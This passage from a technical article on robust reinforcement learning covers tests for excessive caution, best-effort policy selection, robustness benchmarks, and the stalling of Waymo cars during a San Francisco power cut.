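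Another check is to train a separate policy on the worst task alone. If that policy scores 70 with the heaviest load and the robust policy scores 5, an agent that knows the load can do better than the robust policy. If both score 5, the task may be that hard, and more caution will not help.

Averages can also hide an agent that never stops being cautious. The tester can check for this by giving the agent the same current situation after two different histories. At the junction, one driver in ten is aggressive. Suppose the other vehicle has just slowed down, and that aggressive drivers do this with probability 0.1 and courteous ones with probability 0.7. The probability that the driver is aggressive then falls to 1.6 per cent, which is below the 4 per cent at which going becomes better than edging forward. A car that still waits, as it would if the vehicle had sped up, is ignoring the evidence.

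The next step is to tell the car directly that the driver is courteous. If the car now goes, the problem was in its inference. If it still waits, the problem is in the policy or its objective. This check makes sense only where the history is informative. The arm with the peg, for example, gets no information on its way to the box that would justify less caution. The tests should also include misleading histories, such as drivers who brake for a bend rather than to yield, because otherwise they will reward overconfidence.

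| Sign | Likely explanation | Next thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Lower mean, clearly higher tail average | Justified caution | Weigh the exchange, and try a slightly larger α |
| Lower mean, tail no higher | Excessive caution or the wrong uncertainty set | Narrow the range, use regret, or keep the task fixed within each episode |
| Same caution after reassuring and alarming histories | Unused evidence | Supply the true task, then correct the inference or the objective |
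| Everything lower, large differences between seeds | Failed training | Train for the average first, then add a weaker adversary or larger batches |
| Low return even for a policy trained on that task alone | Very hard task or faulty basic training | Check the simulator and the learning algorithm before changing the objective |

### Choosing between policies with the same worst case

Removing some excessive caution doesn't lower the worst-case return, because several policies can share the best worst-case return and still differ in other cases. Along Xu and Mannor's frontier, policies gain nominal return by giving up worst-case return. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, instead choose only among policies that achieve the best worst-case return.

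Write $J_P(\pi)$ for the return of policy π under transition probabilities $P$. A policy π strictly dominates π′ if

$$J_P(\pi) \ge J_P(\pi') \text{ for every } P \in U, \quad \text{and} \quad J_P(\pi) > J_P(\pi') \text{ for some } P \in U.$$

A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. An optimal robust best-effort (ORBE) policy also has the highest possible worst-case return.

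Their example has a starting state with no reward and a second state that gives a reward of 1 per step. The first action reaches the rewarding state with probability ξ and the second with probability 2ξ, where ξ is between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case, ξ is 0 and every policy earns nothing, so a robust algorithm may return either action. At ξ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the second action earns about 6.2 and the first earns 4.5. The second is better at every ξ above 0, so always choosing it is the only ORBE policy.

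Abate and colleagues prove that an ORBE policy always exists when the uncertainty set is rectangular by state. Their algorithm narrows down the candidates in stages and stops when only one remains:

1. Run the usual robust updates and keep every policy with the best worst-case return.
2. Run the updates again on those policies with the most favourable transition probabilities, and keep the best.
3. Move the probabilities slightly from the worst case towards the best case, and keep the policies whose value rises fastest.
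4. Move them slightly back from the best case, and keep the policies whose value falls least.

The method was tested on a slippery grid built to contain many ties. Every move came in two versions with the same worst-case chance of slipping, but in one version the chance could also be lower. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, chose the better version in 21 to 90 per cent of states, depending largely on which version came first in the input file. With the second stage added, it chose the better version in every state. The second stage less than doubles the running time. On a grid of 10,000 states, it raised the time from about 49 to 54 seconds in one set of runs. In a separate implementation, comparing slopes instead added less than 10 per cent.

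Dominance is a weak requirement, though. At the junction with the runaway lorry, going, waiting and edging forward all have a worst case of −100. Going is best with courteous drivers and waiting is best with aggressive ones, while edging forward beats waiting with courteous drivers and going with aggressive ones. None dominates another, so all three are best-effort. If the designer applied the algorithm's second stage, it would pick going, despite the large loss with aggressive drivers. The designer would still need regret or a tail average to choose edging forward.

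The method also handles only exact ties, which trained neural networks almost never produce. Abate and colleagues leave near-ties to future work. A rough substitute is to take the policies whose tail averages are too close to tell apart, choose the one with the highest mean, and test it again on new tasks.

### What current benchmarks measure

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 robot and control tasks and lets the tester disturb the agent's observations, its actions, or the environment itself. The disturbances can be random or adversarial, and can occur at every step or only occasionally. In one test, a language model received the task description, the current state and the reward, and supplied false observations to a four-legged robot. This reduced the robot's return more than random noise in the same range did.

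The breadth is useful for finding weaknesses, but much of it concerns faulty sensors and motors rather than hidden tasks. Gu and colleagues usually measure performance by the return in the original environment, and mention the tail average and the worst case only as alternatives. Their experiments compare learning algorithms with each other but not with an oracle policy or a trivially safe one, so a high score cannot show how much caution was necessary.

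*RRLS* reports the mean and the minimum separately, but its standard grids cover at most three physical parameters per robot. *RobustRLlib* (2026) uses five seeds and 20 episodes per condition. By default, it trains agents on the nominal task and changes the task only in testing, so it measures how well a policy handles changes it has not trained on, rather than a range it has trained on. Its tests on the Isaac Lab simulator use three seeds, and some of the methods there train on randomized tasks while others train only on the nominal one.

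Many papers still report mainly the mean. *Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies* (2026) measures robustness primarily by average reward over 500 random environments. If a policy failed completely in 1 per cent of them, the mean would fall by only about 1 per cent. A tail average, such as the mean reward over the worst 25 environments, could be computed from the same runs.

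### Driverless cars in a power cut

Benchmarks rarely penalize an agent for standing still, but doing so can cause serious problems, as a power cut in San Francisco showed on 20 December 2025. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo wrote that it had set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment.

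Fortune (2025) described videos of cars stopped in the middle of intersections while other drivers swerved around them. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes among the 829 cars that operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The count includes stops for ordinary traffic and other reasons, so it overstates the number caused by dark traffic signals. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported after a hearing in March 2026 that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires.

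Waymo's accounts of the case describe a confirmation procedure and a shortage of timely remote answers, but not the training objective. They therefore cannot show that Waymo trained its cars for the worst case, or that such training made them too cautious. They also give no estimate of how many crashes the waiting prevented, so they do not establish that less caution would have been better overall.

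The problem arose because many cars were waiting at once. A test with one car at one dark signal would have shown only a short delay and a prompt answer. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives each car information it could not get from a single dark signal. A test of any fallback that relies on human help should include the case where every agent needs help at once.
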